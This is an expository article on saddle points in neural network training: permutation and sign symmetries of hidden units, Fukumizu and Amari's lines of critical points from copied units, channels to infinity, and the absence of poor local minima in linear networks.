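# Saddle points and the symmetry of hidden units in neural network training

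## What saddle points are and why hidden units are interchangeable

A saddle point in neural network training is a setting of the weights at which the training error has no slope in any direction, although settings with lower error lie arbitrarily close by. Training slows down near such a point and can look as if it had finished. Some saddle points arise from a symmetry of the network. Hidden units in the same layer are interchangeable, because swapping two of them, together with all their connections, leaves the network's output the same for every input. When units behave alike, training can stall until their weights diverge enough for them to compute different functions.

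### The loss surface and its critical points

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to show how this happens. It takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes

f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁·x) + a₂·tanh(w₂·x) + … + aₙ·tanh(wₙ·x).

Each term is one hidden unit. Unit j sums the inputs, weighted by its incoming weights wⱼ, and passes the sum through the activation function tanh (an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1). It then multiplies the result by its outgoing weight aⱼ and adds it to the output. Most networks also give each unit a constant term, the bias, and stack several layers. The units are called "hidden" because the task specifies only the inputs and the desired outputs. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which described the now standard way of computing a network's gradients, noted that training therefore has to determine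 what each hidden unit represents.

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A common choice is the average of ½(f(x) − y)² over the training examples, where y is the correct answer for x. The loss surface is the loss as a function of all the weights. Ten hidden units with one input have twenty weights, so the surface lies over a twenty-dimensional space even for a network this small. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and moves every weight a small step downhill in proportion to its slope. Theorists mostly study gradient flow, the limit as the step size goes to zero, in which the weights move continuously with a velocity equal to minus the gradient.

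Gradient descent stops only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, divide critical points into the usual three types. A local minimum has no nearby parameter setting with lower loss, and a local maximum has none with higher loss. Every other critical point is a saddle point, which has settings with higher loss and settings with lower loss arbitrarily close to it. A local minimum does harm only if it is a "poor local minimum", meaning that its loss is well above the lowest the network can reach.

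The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, usually determines a critical point's type. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss surface along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the surface curves upward in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, the point is a saddle. The fraction of eigenvalues that are negative is called the index of the critical point. A saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue is called a strict saddle, and a small step along the corresponding direction lowers the loss.

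The eigenvalue test can be inconclusive when the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero. The function x² − y⁴ has a saddle at the origin, since it falls along the y-axis, but its Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and 0. A saddle whose Hessian has a zero eigenvalue is called degenerate. Some degenerate saddles also have a negative eigenvalue and so are strict; in the others, only higher derivatives reveal the direction of descent. Adding layers to a network can produce this second kind. For example, a chain of two weights whose product should be 1 has loss ½(1 − ab)². At a = b = 0 the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is an ordinary strict saddle. With a third weight, the loss becomes ½(1 − abc)², and every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study the same situation in deep networks, which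 begin training close to such a point if their initial weights are small.

### How long it takes to leave a saddle

The loss L = x² − c·y², with c a positive constant, has a strict saddle at the origin. Its gradient is (2x, −2cy), so under gradient flow x shrinks as e^(−2t) while y grows as e^(2ct). If training starts at y = 0.000001, y must grow by a factor of a million to reach 1, which takes ln(1,000,000)/(2c), or about 6.9/c, time units. That is 6.9 time units when c = 1 and 691 when c = 0.01.

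Throughout those 691 time units, y moves in the right direction. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, make the same general point about strict saddles without zero eigenvalues: gradient descent steps in the right direction along every eigenvector, but the size of the step is proportional to the curvature, so progress is slow where the downward curve is gentle. The time needed to leave the neighbourhood of such a saddle, called the escape time, depends only weakly on the starting distance. Starting a million times closer, at y = 10⁻¹², only doubles it. At a degenerate saddle, the escape time depends much more strongly on the starting distance. On x² − y⁴, going from y = 0.000001 to y = 1 takes about 125 billion time units, because the escape time grows as a power of the inverse of the starting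 distance rather than as its logarithm. Rawal and DeWeese derive both kinds of growth for deep networks, depending on how many layers start with small weights.

Gradient descent never escapes if it starts at exactly y = 0, but a random start lands on that line with probability zero. Rawal and DeWeese summarise theorems that extend this to strict saddles in general. The guarantee covers only where gradient descent ends up, and it can still take exponentially long to get past a succession of saddles.

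The loss curve of the slow case shows why people easily mistake plateaus for local minima in practice, as Fukumizu and Amari warned. A plateau is a long stretch of training with almost no improvement in the loss. After 576 of the 691 time units, y has grown only to 0.1 and the loss is 0.0001 below its value at the saddle. The other 99 per cent of the descent to y = 1 happens in the last sixth of the time. Anyone who stops before this sudden drop sees only the flat part, where the gradient is close to zero, as it is at a local minimum.

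In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) trained small networks hundreds of times on exclusive-or, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two runs got stuck, still giving an output of 0.5 for two of the four input patterns after 6,587 presentations of each pattern, and the report described this as a local minimum. More training only enlarged the weights, but a higher learning rate (a larger step size) freed the network. Fukumizu and Amari cite later proofs that exclusive-or has no local minima at finite weights. According to these proofs, the supposed minima lie at infinitely large weights, and a descending path leads from every finite setting to the global minimum. If so, the two runs had probably entered a very flat region rather than a true minimum.

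### Counting equivalent settings of the weights

The sum that defines f(x) does not depend on the order of its terms. If units 1 and 2 swap their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, the network moves to a different point on the loss surface but computes the same function and has the same loss. This is permutation symmetry, and a layer of n units has n! such orderings. Tanh units have a further symmetry because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight does not change its contribution. Each unit can be flipped independently, which gives 2ⁿ sign combinations for each ordering (*Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution*, 2011). Ten units therefore have 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of the weights.

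Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* that the full count of orderings holds only if all units differ, since exchanging two identical units leads back to the same point. With several hidden layers, the counts multiply. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) report in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that, under known conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if they differ by reorderings and sign flips. ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, lack the sign flip, but one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number without changing the network's function. Attention heads, the parallel components inside a transformer layer, can be reordered just as hidden units can.

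Any of the billions of copies of a solution will do, but the loss surface between them causes difficulty. Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8*, show that averaging the weights over all n! orderings of a trained layer gives a layer of identical units. If the surface were convex, or bowl-shaped, the averaged network would have to be at least as good as the trained one. It plainly is not, so the surface is not convex. Brea and colleagues construct paths from a minimum to a reordered copy of it by merging two units and separating them again with their roles exchanged, and each path must contain a saddle point.

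### Why identical units stay identical

Take two tanh units and a single input, so that f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁·x) + a₂·tanh(w₂·x), and write e = f(x) − y for the error on one example. With the squared loss above, the slopes for unit 1 are

∂L/∂a₁ = average of e·tanh(w₁·x)

∂L/∂w₁ = average of e·a₁·(1 − tanh²(w₁·x))·x

and those for unit 2 are the same with the subscripts changed. The error e is common to both. If a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂, the slopes agree too, every step changes both units by the same amount, and they are still identical after it. The network computes 2a·tanh(w·x) for as long as training lasts. It has two units but an effective width of one, meaning that a single unit could compute the same function. Both pairs of weights have to match for this: if w₁ = w₂ but a₁ ≠ a₂, the factors a₁ and a₂ in the slopes will in general pull the incoming weights apart.

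*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves the result for a general layer, whose units may be neurons, convolutional kernels (the small filters of image networks) or attention heads. The paper describes the settings with two equal units as an invariant manifold, which means that gradient flow starting there never leaves. Estimating the gradient from a few examples at a time, as most training does, doesn't separate the units, because both receive the same examples. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, does separate them, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

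Rumelhart and colleagues observed in 1985 that a network with equal starting weights can never learn a task that needs unequal ones, so they started from small random weights, which is still the usual remedy. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) recommends drawing every weight independently at random as perhaps the simplest cure. Relying on hardware noise, the tiny irregularities in a machine's arithmetic, works less well. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) reports on a network whose units began identical and had only this noise to separate them. In several runs, they separated too slowly for the network to recover fully within 200 passes through the data.

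Random weights remove exact ties, but near-ties also matter, because two units that differ only a little can stay nearly the same for a long time. We can describe the two units by their average and their difference d. Swapping them turns d into −d and leaves the loss unchanged. A smooth function with equal values at d and −d has zero slope at d = 0, so at a tie only curvature can separate the units, whatever the data. If the loss is also stationary in the average and curves downward in d, the point is a saddle like the one in x² − c·y², and d grows from its initial value as y did. If the downward curvature is slight, this growth is slow.

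Symmetry breaking is the process by which such units come to differ. It can lead to specialisation, a state in which each unit handles a distinct part of the task. Dauphin and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which all hidden units compute similar functions during an initial plateau, which ends when the units differentiate.

### Two claims about training

The claim that symmetry among hidden units produces saddles that delay specialisation is separate from the much larger claim that saddles, rather than poor local minima, account for most of the difficulty of training neural networks. Neither claim implies the other. Delays caused by symmetry could be a small part of the difficulty, and saddles could account for most of it even if most of them were unrelated to interchangeable units.

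For a long time the main worry was local minima. Fukumizu and Amari wrote in 1999 that people generally believed the error surface had many of them and had put great effort into avoiding them, although no one had rigorously proved that they existed in general. But Rumelhart and colleagues had reported in 1986 that networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and then only when they had just enough connections for the task. The claim that saddles are the greater obstacle became prominent with Dauphin and colleagues in 2014. Some of the evidence on both claims comes from proofs about the loss surface, including one that duplicating a unit turns a solution of a smaller network into a critical point of a larger one. Other evidence comes from solvable models of training, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. Researchers have also searched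 real networks for critical points, compared optimisers that handle negative curvature differently, and altered the symmetry itself to see whether training gets easier.

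## Proofs that solutions of smaller networks become saddles of larger ones

A network with ten hidden units can compute everything that a network with nine can, for example by using two of its units as copies of one. Suppose we train a nine-unit network to its best setting, then add a tenth unit in this way without changing the network's function. Fukumizu and Amari worked out what kind of point the larger network then occupies on its loss surface. Their theorems hold for any training data, any of the usual loss functions, and tanh and similar activation functions, but only for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

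### Copying a unit

Take one unit of the smaller network, with outgoing weight a = 2 and incoming weights w. The formulas are simpler if we count the bias as one more incoming weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. At a critical point of the smaller network, the slopes for this unit are zero:

average of e·tanh(w·x) = 0

average of e·a·(1 − tanh²(w·x))·x = 0

where e is again the error on one example. Now give the network a second unit with the same incoming weights, and split the outgoing weight of 2 into 0.6 for one copy and 1.4 for the other. The pair contributes 0.6·tanh(w·x) + 1.4·tanh(w·x) = 2·tanh(w·x), exactly as the single unit did, so e stays the same on every example. Each copy's outgoing weight has the slope in the first line, which is zero. The second line contains the outgoing weight as a factor, so the slope for the first copy's incoming weights is 0.3 times the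 old one, and the slope for the second copy's is 0.7 times the old one. Both are zero as well, and nothing has changed for the remaining units. The larger network is therefore at a critical point too.

The argument holds for any share, not just 0.3. If the first copy's share is λ, the outgoing weights are λa and (1 − λ)a, and every λ gives a critical point with the same loss. λ can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, when a = 2, λ = 1.5 gives outgoing weights of 3 and −1. The critical points therefore form an infinite straight line in the larger network's weight space. Copying a different unit gives a different line, as does each reordering or sign flip of the units. The two copies have identical weights only at λ = ½. Elsewhere they share incoming weights but not outgoing ones, and the gradient is zero only because the smaller network was already at a critical point.

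Fukumizu and Amari also describe a second way to add a unit, with an outgoing weight of zero and incoming weights of zero apart from the bias, so that the unit's output is constant. This again gives a line of critical points, one for each value of the bias, and all of them are saddles. In the proof, the unit's incoming weights move slightly away from zero while its outgoing weight stays at zero. The function and the loss do not change, but the slope of the loss with respect to the outgoing weight is in general no longer zero, so changing that weight raises the loss in one direction and lowers it in the other. Since these settings lie arbitrarily close to the critical point and have the same loss, the critical point is a saddle.

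### Which parts of the line are minima

Copied units need a closer look, because the line of copies can contain local minima. To see when it does, pull the incoming weights of the two copies apart by a small vector δ, moving the first to w + (1 − λ)δ and the second to w − λδ. This keeps their weighted average at w. In a Taylor expansion of tanh the first-order terms cancel, and the pair's contribution to the output changes by

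½·λ(1 − λ)·a·(δ·x)²·tanh″(w·x),

where tanh″ is the second derivative of tanh. Multiplying by the error and averaging over the examples gives the change in the loss:

½·λ(1 − λ)·δᵀA₂δ, with A₂ = average of e·a·tanh″(w·x)·x·xᵀ.

A₂ is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each incoming weight. (Fukumizu and Amari use the sum over examples instead of the average, which makes no difference to the signs.) It depends on the data and on the smaller network's solution, but not on λ. The share enters only through the factor λ(1 − λ), which is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside. At λ = 0.3 it is 0.21, and at λ = 1.5 it is −0.75. Moving λ past 0 or 1 therefore reverses the sign of every curvature in the directions that separate the copies. Their Theorem 3 follows from this:

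| Eigenvalues of A₂ | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | local minima | saddles |
| all negative | saddles | local minima |
| some positive, some negative | saddles | saddles |

The points λ = 0 and λ = 1 are saddles in every case.

The theorem assumes that the smaller network's solution is a local minimum whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. At a copied point, the larger network's Hessian splits into three independent parts: the smaller network's Hessian, a zero for movement along the line, and λ(1 − λ)A₂ for separating the copies. The assumption makes the first part positive, so the third determines whether the point is a minimum or a saddle. If the smaller solution were a saddle, the directions that lower its loss would still exist in the larger network. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized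 Neural Networks*, prove that adding units in this way never turns a saddle into a local minimum. If the smaller network fits every example exactly, all errors are zero, so A₂ is zero and the copied points are global minima.

When A₂ has eigenvalues of one sign only, the larger network has local minima at which it computes a function that the smaller one can also compute. Fukumizu and Amari presented this as the first rigorous proof that such networks have local minima (other constructions followed). These minima are unusual because the parameters can move continuously from one of them to a saddle without changing the network's function or loss.

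### How noise finds the way out

Fukumizu and Amari checked the smallest case numerically. The larger network had one input, two hidden units and no biases, with the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) as its activation function. The target was a sum of two such units plus slight noise, so a nearly perfect fit was possible. With one incoming weight per unit, A₂ is a single number and cannot have mixed signs, so unless it is exactly zero, some part of the line must consist of local minima. Gradient descent on the one-unit network ended at an outgoing weight of 0.984 and an incoming weight of 0.475, where A₂ was 1.910. They split this unit in half and found a higher loss at all of a million random points nearby, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each weight. This was a poor local minimum because both units computed the same function, while the task needed two different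 ones.

Gradient flow that reaches such a stretch of minima stays there. Training on one example at a time keeps moving the weights, because the gradient from a single example is not zero even where the average gradient is. The upward curvature pulls the weights back toward the line, but the loss is constant along it, so λ wanders at random. It moves slowly because both outgoing weights receive the same update from every example while the incoming weights are equal. The difference between the outgoing weights changes only through the slight mismatches that noise keeps creating between the incoming weights. Eventually λ passes 0 or 1, the curvature turns negative, and the two units separate.

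A second simulation used a network with two inputs and three hidden units, so A₂ was a two-by-two matrix. Its eigenvalues often had opposite signs, but for some training sets and starting weights they had the same sign. Fukumizu and Amari started the network close to one of the resulting minima and trained it one example at a time. The error stayed on a plateau for about 50,000 passes through the 100 examples, then dropped steeply as the incoming weights of the two nearly identical units suddenly moved away from their shared value. The simulation shows that these minima can cause plateaus, but because it began next to one, it doesn't show how often ordinary training reaches them. Fukumizu and Amari also left open whether such points are the only cause of plateaus.

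### How often the stretches of minima occur

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training small networks ends on a stable stretch of one of these lines, where at least two units share their incoming weights. They trained networks with two inputs, one to five hidden units and one output from random starting weights, following gradient flow until it converged, and ran each size between 100 and 1,600 times. Without biases, 10 to 30 per cent of the runs ended on such a stretch. With biases, almost none did. A bias adds a row and a column to A₂, so one more eigenvalue must have the same sign as the others, which is less likely. Nobody has a general rule for when the signs all match.

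Having several outputs also makes minima less likely. Each unit then has one outgoing weight per output, and the slope for each of its incoming weights is a sum of one term per output. Suppose a unit has outgoing weights (1, 1) and the two terms for one of its incoming weights are 3 and −3, which cancel. If the unit is split into copies with outgoing weights (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), the terms are 0.9 and −0.9 for the first copy and 2.1 and −2.1 for the second, so the gradient is still zero. Copies with (0.31, 0.3) and (0.69, 0.7) together compute the same function, but their slopes are 0.03 and −0.03, so gradient descent moves their incoming weights in opposite directions. Every point on the critical line therefore has neighbours with the same loss and a non-zero gradient, and must be a saddle by the argument used above for the constant unit.

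This reasoning requires at least one of the separate terms to be non-zero. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact conditions for any number of copies. With more than one output, a copied minimum is a saddle for all non-zero shares if the counterpart of A₂ has eigenvalues of both signs, or if its eigenvalues all have one sign and at least one of the separate terms is non-zero. Most classifiers have one output per class, and a hidden layer deep inside a network feeds many units in the next layer, so the stretches of local minima may be largely peculiar to networks with a single output.

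ReLU units are a different kind of exception. If a ReLU unit's weighted input is negative on every training example, the unit outputs zero on all of them, and small changes to its weights leave the output at zero. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that a local minimum of the smaller network always remains a local minimum when such inactive units are added. Under mild conditions, the same minimum gives only saddles if the added units are instead copies of an existing ReLU unit.

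### Saddles between equivalent solutions

Brea and colleagues reach these critical points by starting from the larger network and constructing paths between reordered copies of a solution. Their algorithm merges two units by reducing the distance between the units' incoming weights in small steps, minimising the loss over all the other weights after each step. When the distance reaches zero, the merged pair acts as a single unit and the loss is as low as local adjustments can make it. The weights then correspond to a critical point of a network with one unit fewer, so they lie on one of Fukumizu and Amari's lines. Outgoing weight can move from one merged unit to the other without changing the loss until both have the same amount. At this midpoint, which Brea and colleagues call a permutation point, the units exchange places.

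Brea and colleagues followed such paths in networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The networks had two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 units each, and a copy of each network learned to reproduce the original's ten outputs while the algorithm merged two units in its second hidden layer. In most runs the loss rose steadily all the way to the permutation point, which indicates that the point was a saddle. In a few runs the path crossed a saddle earlier. The barrier was lower in networks with larger layers, and accuracy on the training images fell only slightly. But they had picked pairs of units with similar incoming weights, so merging two arbitrary units could raise the loss considerably more.

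Once two hidden units have merged, the layer's units can be reordered in any way without changing the loss. Transferring all of one merged unit's outgoing weight to the other leaves the first unit with no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can change freely. They can then be changed to match those of a third unit. Transferring the third unit's outgoing weight to the first frees the third unit to move in the same way, and repeating these steps can produce any order. A single merger therefore connects all n! orderings of a solution with n hidden units, although the path from the solution to the merger may cross a higher saddle.

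Brea and colleagues also conclude that the Hessian at a permutation point has at least as many zero eigenvalues as the next layer has units, because outgoing weight can move between the merged units separately for each receiving unit. They say that every point in the flat region spanned by these movements is critical. The loss is constant over this region, but Fukumizu and Amari had already noted that with several outputs most of it is not critical, as the example with slopes of 0.03 and −0.03 illustrates. The Hessian is certain to have that many zero eigenvalues only if the slope terms vanish for each receiving unit separately, as they do when there is just one receiving unit. A permutation point in a deep network may therefore be less flat than Brea and colleagues claim, and easier to leave.

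### Counting saddles as networks widen

When a layer of n units reproduces a layer of n − 1 different units, one of those n − 1 must appear twice. Each choice of the repeated unit allows n!/2 arrangements, so there are (n − 1)n!/2 permutation points, or (n − 1)/2 for every ordering of a global minimum. In a layer of ten units, a solution has 3,628,800 orderings, and each solution of the nine-unit layer produces 16,329,600 permutation points. If two units are redundant, the number rises to 30,240,000. Brea and colleagues show that for K redundant units in a very wide layer, the ratio of permutation points to orderings grows at least in proportion to nᴷ.

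These figures compare saddles with isolated global minima, and the comparison changes if the network has more units than the task needs. Şimşek and colleagues consider a task for which the smallest network that solves it exactly has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its units. Adding one unit to each hidden layer is enough to join these separate solutions into a single connected set. The set is made of flat pieces, in which the surplus units either share the incoming weights of other units or have outgoing weights that cancel. If the task needs three units and the network has four, there are 60 pieces. In 24 of them, one unit has an outgoing weight of zero and incoming weights that can take any value. In the other 36, two units share their incoming weights.

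Şimşek and colleagues counted these pieces and the corresponding pieces of critical points copied from networks too small for the task. The copied critical points have far more pieces than the global minima when the larger network has few surplus units, but far fewer when it has many. For a task that needs ten units, an eleven-unit network has 239,500,800 pieces of global minima, whereas a single critical point of a nine-unit network reappears in it as 419,126,400 pieces. In a thirty-unit network, the global minima outnumber the copies of that nine-unit critical point by at least about twenty to one.

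The crossover fits a simulation in the same work. A teacher network with four hidden units supplied the targets, and students with five and 45 hidden units each trained from 50 random starts. Only a fraction of the five-unit students found a global minimum, while the 45-unit students did so consistently. The count alone cannot explain this result, because it gives each piece the same weight regardless of the size of the region of starting points that leads to it, and it includes saddles that training may never come near. The simulation does not record whether the failed students had stopped at copies of smaller solutions.

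### Convolutional kernels and attention heads

These results depend little on the type of unit. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the loss surface of a deep network contains all critical points of all narrower networks of the same depth. The result extends to convolutional networks, where narrower means having fewer channels. A longer follow-up, *Embedding Principle* (2021), derives the same result by adding one unit at a time. This allows any number of extra units in any layers, and it works for any data, loss or activation function.

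Zhang and colleagues generalize the argument to cover attention heads. They define a unit as any part of a layer whose output is added to that of the other parts and is the product of its outgoing weights and some function of its incoming weights. In an attention head, the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, act as incoming weights. The value matrix, which determines what gets passed on, acts as the outgoing weights. One can therefore replace a head with two that have the same query and key matrices as the original and value matrices that are, say, 0.3 and 0.7 times the original. If the smaller model was at a critical point, the larger one is too.

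Copying works for every kind of unit, but three other constructions need units with special properties. Fukumizu and Amari had already found one of these, which adds a silent unit whose output is always zero. Zhang and colleagues found the other two, one for ReLU-like units and one for linear units, and matched each of the four constructions with an invariant manifold.

| Property of the unit | How to add a unit at a critical point | Relation that gradient flow preserves |
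|---|---|---|
| none needed | copy the incoming weights and split the outgoing ones | two units agree in all their weights |
| some incoming weights give zero output for every input | use those incoming weights, with outgoing weights of zero | a unit stays in that silent state |
| scaling the incoming weights scales the output, as in ReLU units | copy the incoming weights times a factor and adjust the outgoing ones | one unit's weights are a multiple of another's |
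| the output is linear in the incoming weights | mix the incoming weights of several units and adjust the outgoing ones | one unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others' |

An example of the third row is a ReLU unit with an outgoing weight of 2. A new unit with three times its incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 0.2 contributes as much as the original would with an outgoing weight of 0.6, so reducing the original's outgoing weight to 1.4 leaves the total unchanged. The factor that multiplies the incoming weights, here 3, must not be negative for ReLU units. The second row applies to tanh units and to linear attention, which omits the softmax that turns scores between positions into proportions. It does not apply to standard attention, because a head whose queries and keys are all zero still averages over all positions instead of outputting zero.

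Each relation in the last column lowers the network's effective width by one. Breaking one relation with a small push puts the network on a manifold whose effective width is one higher, and gradient flow can follow that manifold to the next copied solution. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, networks that started from small weights passed such saddles, but only those built by the second, third or fourth construction, never plain copies. The line that Fukumizu and Amari discovered exists for every kind of unit, but these networks did not slow down there.

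An invariant manifold confines training only if training starts exactly on it. Şimşek and colleagues prove that if all units start out different, gradient flow never makes two of them identical in finite time. Two units can still become identical in the limit, if the manifold where they are identical contains a critical point that attracts trajectories from outside the manifold. This happens in the one-input example at λ = ½, where a local minimum lies on that manifold.

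Zhang and colleagues left open whether their list of manifolds is complete. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) address this question for sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave whatever the training data and loss function. Such sets depend only on the architecture. For typical networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function given by a power series, they prove that all such sets come from symmetries. Their simplest example is a network with two exponential units, a₁·exp(w₁x) + a₂·exp(w₂x). It has exactly three such sets: the whole weight space, the settings at which both units are identical, and everything except those settings. For deeper networks, they derive a large family of these sets from symmetry but cannot yet rule out others. In any of these networks, a particular data set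 may create additional sets that gradient flow cannot leave.

### Channels that look like minima

Martinelli and colleagues took a trained network with four inputs and three hidden units, duplicated one unit with λ = 1.5, and nudged the network off the resulting line of critical points in each of the two directions of steepest downward curvature. One nudge led to an ordinary minimum. After the other, the loss kept falling, but more and more slowly, while the two copies' incoming weights moved closer together and their outgoing weights grew without limit, one positive and one negative. The network had entered what they call a channel to infinity. Such channels run parallel to the lines of copied critical points, though not necessarily close to them.

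An example with one input explains why the loss keeps falling. Let σ be the activation function, and give two units the incoming weights w + 0.01 and w − 0.01 and the outgoing weights 51 and −49. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is very close to

2·σ(w·x) + x·σ′(w·x),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The first term is an ordinary unit with an outgoing weight of 2. The second is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that opens and closes with w·x. No single unit of the original kind can compute this term. Two units approximate it better the closer their incoming weights are, provided that their outgoing weights grow to compensate. Halving the gap calls for outgoing weights of 101 and −99.

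The loss in a channel exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to ε², where ε is half the distance between the incoming weights (0.01 in the example). The outgoing weights grow as 1/ε, and the slope of the loss along the channel falls as ε³. Doubling the outgoing weights therefore divides the slope by eight, and gradient flow needs about sixteen times as long to reach weights twice as large.

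To find out how often training enters channels, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from ordinary random starting weights. Most had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 units, some had two or three hidden layers, and all had biases. The tasks were to fit a standard test function and random functions of varying roughness. A run counted as ending in a channel only if its weights had become very large, two units had almost parallel incoming weights, and more than 90 per cent of the movement was along the channel. A substantial share of runs met these criteria on every task, and more did when the target function was rough. Exact duplicates hardly ever occurred in these networks. This suggests that, for networks with biases, the regions around the copied lines matter more in practice than the lines themselves.

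Someone watching the training would probably mistake a channel for a flat local minimum, because the loss hardly changes, the gradient is almost zero and the weights are still finite. Even solvers that follow gradient flow closely progressed so slowly that 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred. Ordinary gradient descent stops earlier, because the surface gets steeper across the channel as it flattens along it. The largest curvature grows as 1/ε², and gradient descent becomes unstable once it exceeds 2 divided by the step size. The smallest ε it can reach is therefore proportional to the square root of the step size, so a step size a hundred times smaller takes the network only ten times further. A penalty on large weights also stops training partway along the channel.

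There is no general proof that each channel ends in a local minimum at infinity. Martinelli and colleagues showed it by calculation for a network with four weights, and in larger networks they found that the loss kept falling as they repeatedly halved ε. Runs that ended in channels had losses similar to those of runs that ended at finite minima, and in the four-weight example the best solution lay at the end of a channel. Martinelli and colleagues also expect channels in transformers and convolutional networks, but had not yet measured how common they are there.

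## Proofs for and against poor local minima

Theorists have proved that some kinds of network have no poor local minima, but they have also constructed poor minima in only slightly different kinds. The strongest proofs that none exist are for linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums without applying an activation function.

### Linear networks with one hidden layer

A linear network computes a linear function of its input however many layers it has. Its loss is still not convex, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights a and b. If the correct output for the input 1 is 1, the loss is

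L = ½(1 − ab)².

The loss L = ½(1 − ab)² has slopes ∂L/∂a = −b(1 − ab) and ∂L/∂b = −a(1 − ab). Both slopes and the loss are zero wherever ab = 1. If ab is not 1, both slopes are zero only at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½. A small step from there with a = b = t lowers the loss to ½(1 − t²)², and a small step with a = −b = t raises it to ½(1 + t²)². The origin is therefore a saddle, and every other critical point is a global minimum.

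The global minima form two separate curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Only a saddle lies between them. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) therefore uses this loss as a counterexample to the claim that there must be a poor local minimum between separate sets of global minima. The many reordered copies of a solution in a larger network do not imply poor minima either.

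Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is a global minimum in certain linear networks with one hidden layer. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) restates their theorem with its conditions. The loss must be squared error, the network must have as many outputs as inputs and fewer hidden units than inputs, and the data must satisfy some mild requirements (certain matrices must be invertible, and one must have distinct eigenvalues).

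The proof relies on the loss being convex in either layer's weights while the other layer's stay fixed. The outgoing weights limit which combinations of outputs the network can produce, and within those limits finding the best incoming weights is an ordinary least-squares problem. Only the choice of output combinations remains. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the best linear function has three perpendicular input directions, which it multiplies by 3, 2 and 1. (These are its singular directions and singular values.) A network with two hidden units can reproduce at most two of them. At every critical point, it reproduces some directions exactly and outputs nothing for the others. Leaving aside any noise that no linear function could fit, its loss is half the sum of the squares of the missing values:

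| Singular values that the network reproduces | Loss | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | global minimum |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | saddle |
| 3 | 2.5 | saddle |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | saddle |
| 2 | 5 | saddle |
| 1 | 6.5 | saddle |
| none | 7 | saddle |

A network that reproduces 3 and 1 can reduce its loss by gradually turning the weaker direction towards the missing one. After a turn of θ, the loss is 2 − 1.5·sin²θ, which falls from the start and reaches 0.5 at a right angle. A network that reproduces only one direction has unused capacity and can learn a missing direction in the same way that a and b leave the origin in the smallest example. Kawaguchi proves that every saddle is strict in networks with one hidden layer.

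### Why depth adds degenerate saddles

Kawaguchi's main theorem extends the result to linear networks of any depth and any layer widths. Every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle, but in networks with two or more hidden layers, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles.

The chain of three weights with loss ½(1 − abc)² shows how non-strict saddles arise. Apart from the global minima, its critical points are the settings in which at least two of the weights are zero. When b = c = 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues a, −a and 0, so the saddle is strict unless a is also zero. At the origin, the product abc stays zero unless all three weights change, but the Hessian captures only the effect of changing at most two at once. The loss can therefore fall only at third order. Setting a = b = c = t, for example, gives a loss of about ½ − t³ for small t. The same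 happens in a wider network if three of its weight matrices are zero. A network with one hidden layer has only two matrices, so changing both can lower the loss at second order.

Kawaguchi also shows that a saddle of a deep linear network must be strict if the product of all the matrices between the first and the last has the highest rank that the narrowest hidden layer allows. In the three-weight chain, this condition means that b is not zero. The condition is not necessary, since the saddle at a = 2 and b = c = 0 is also strict.

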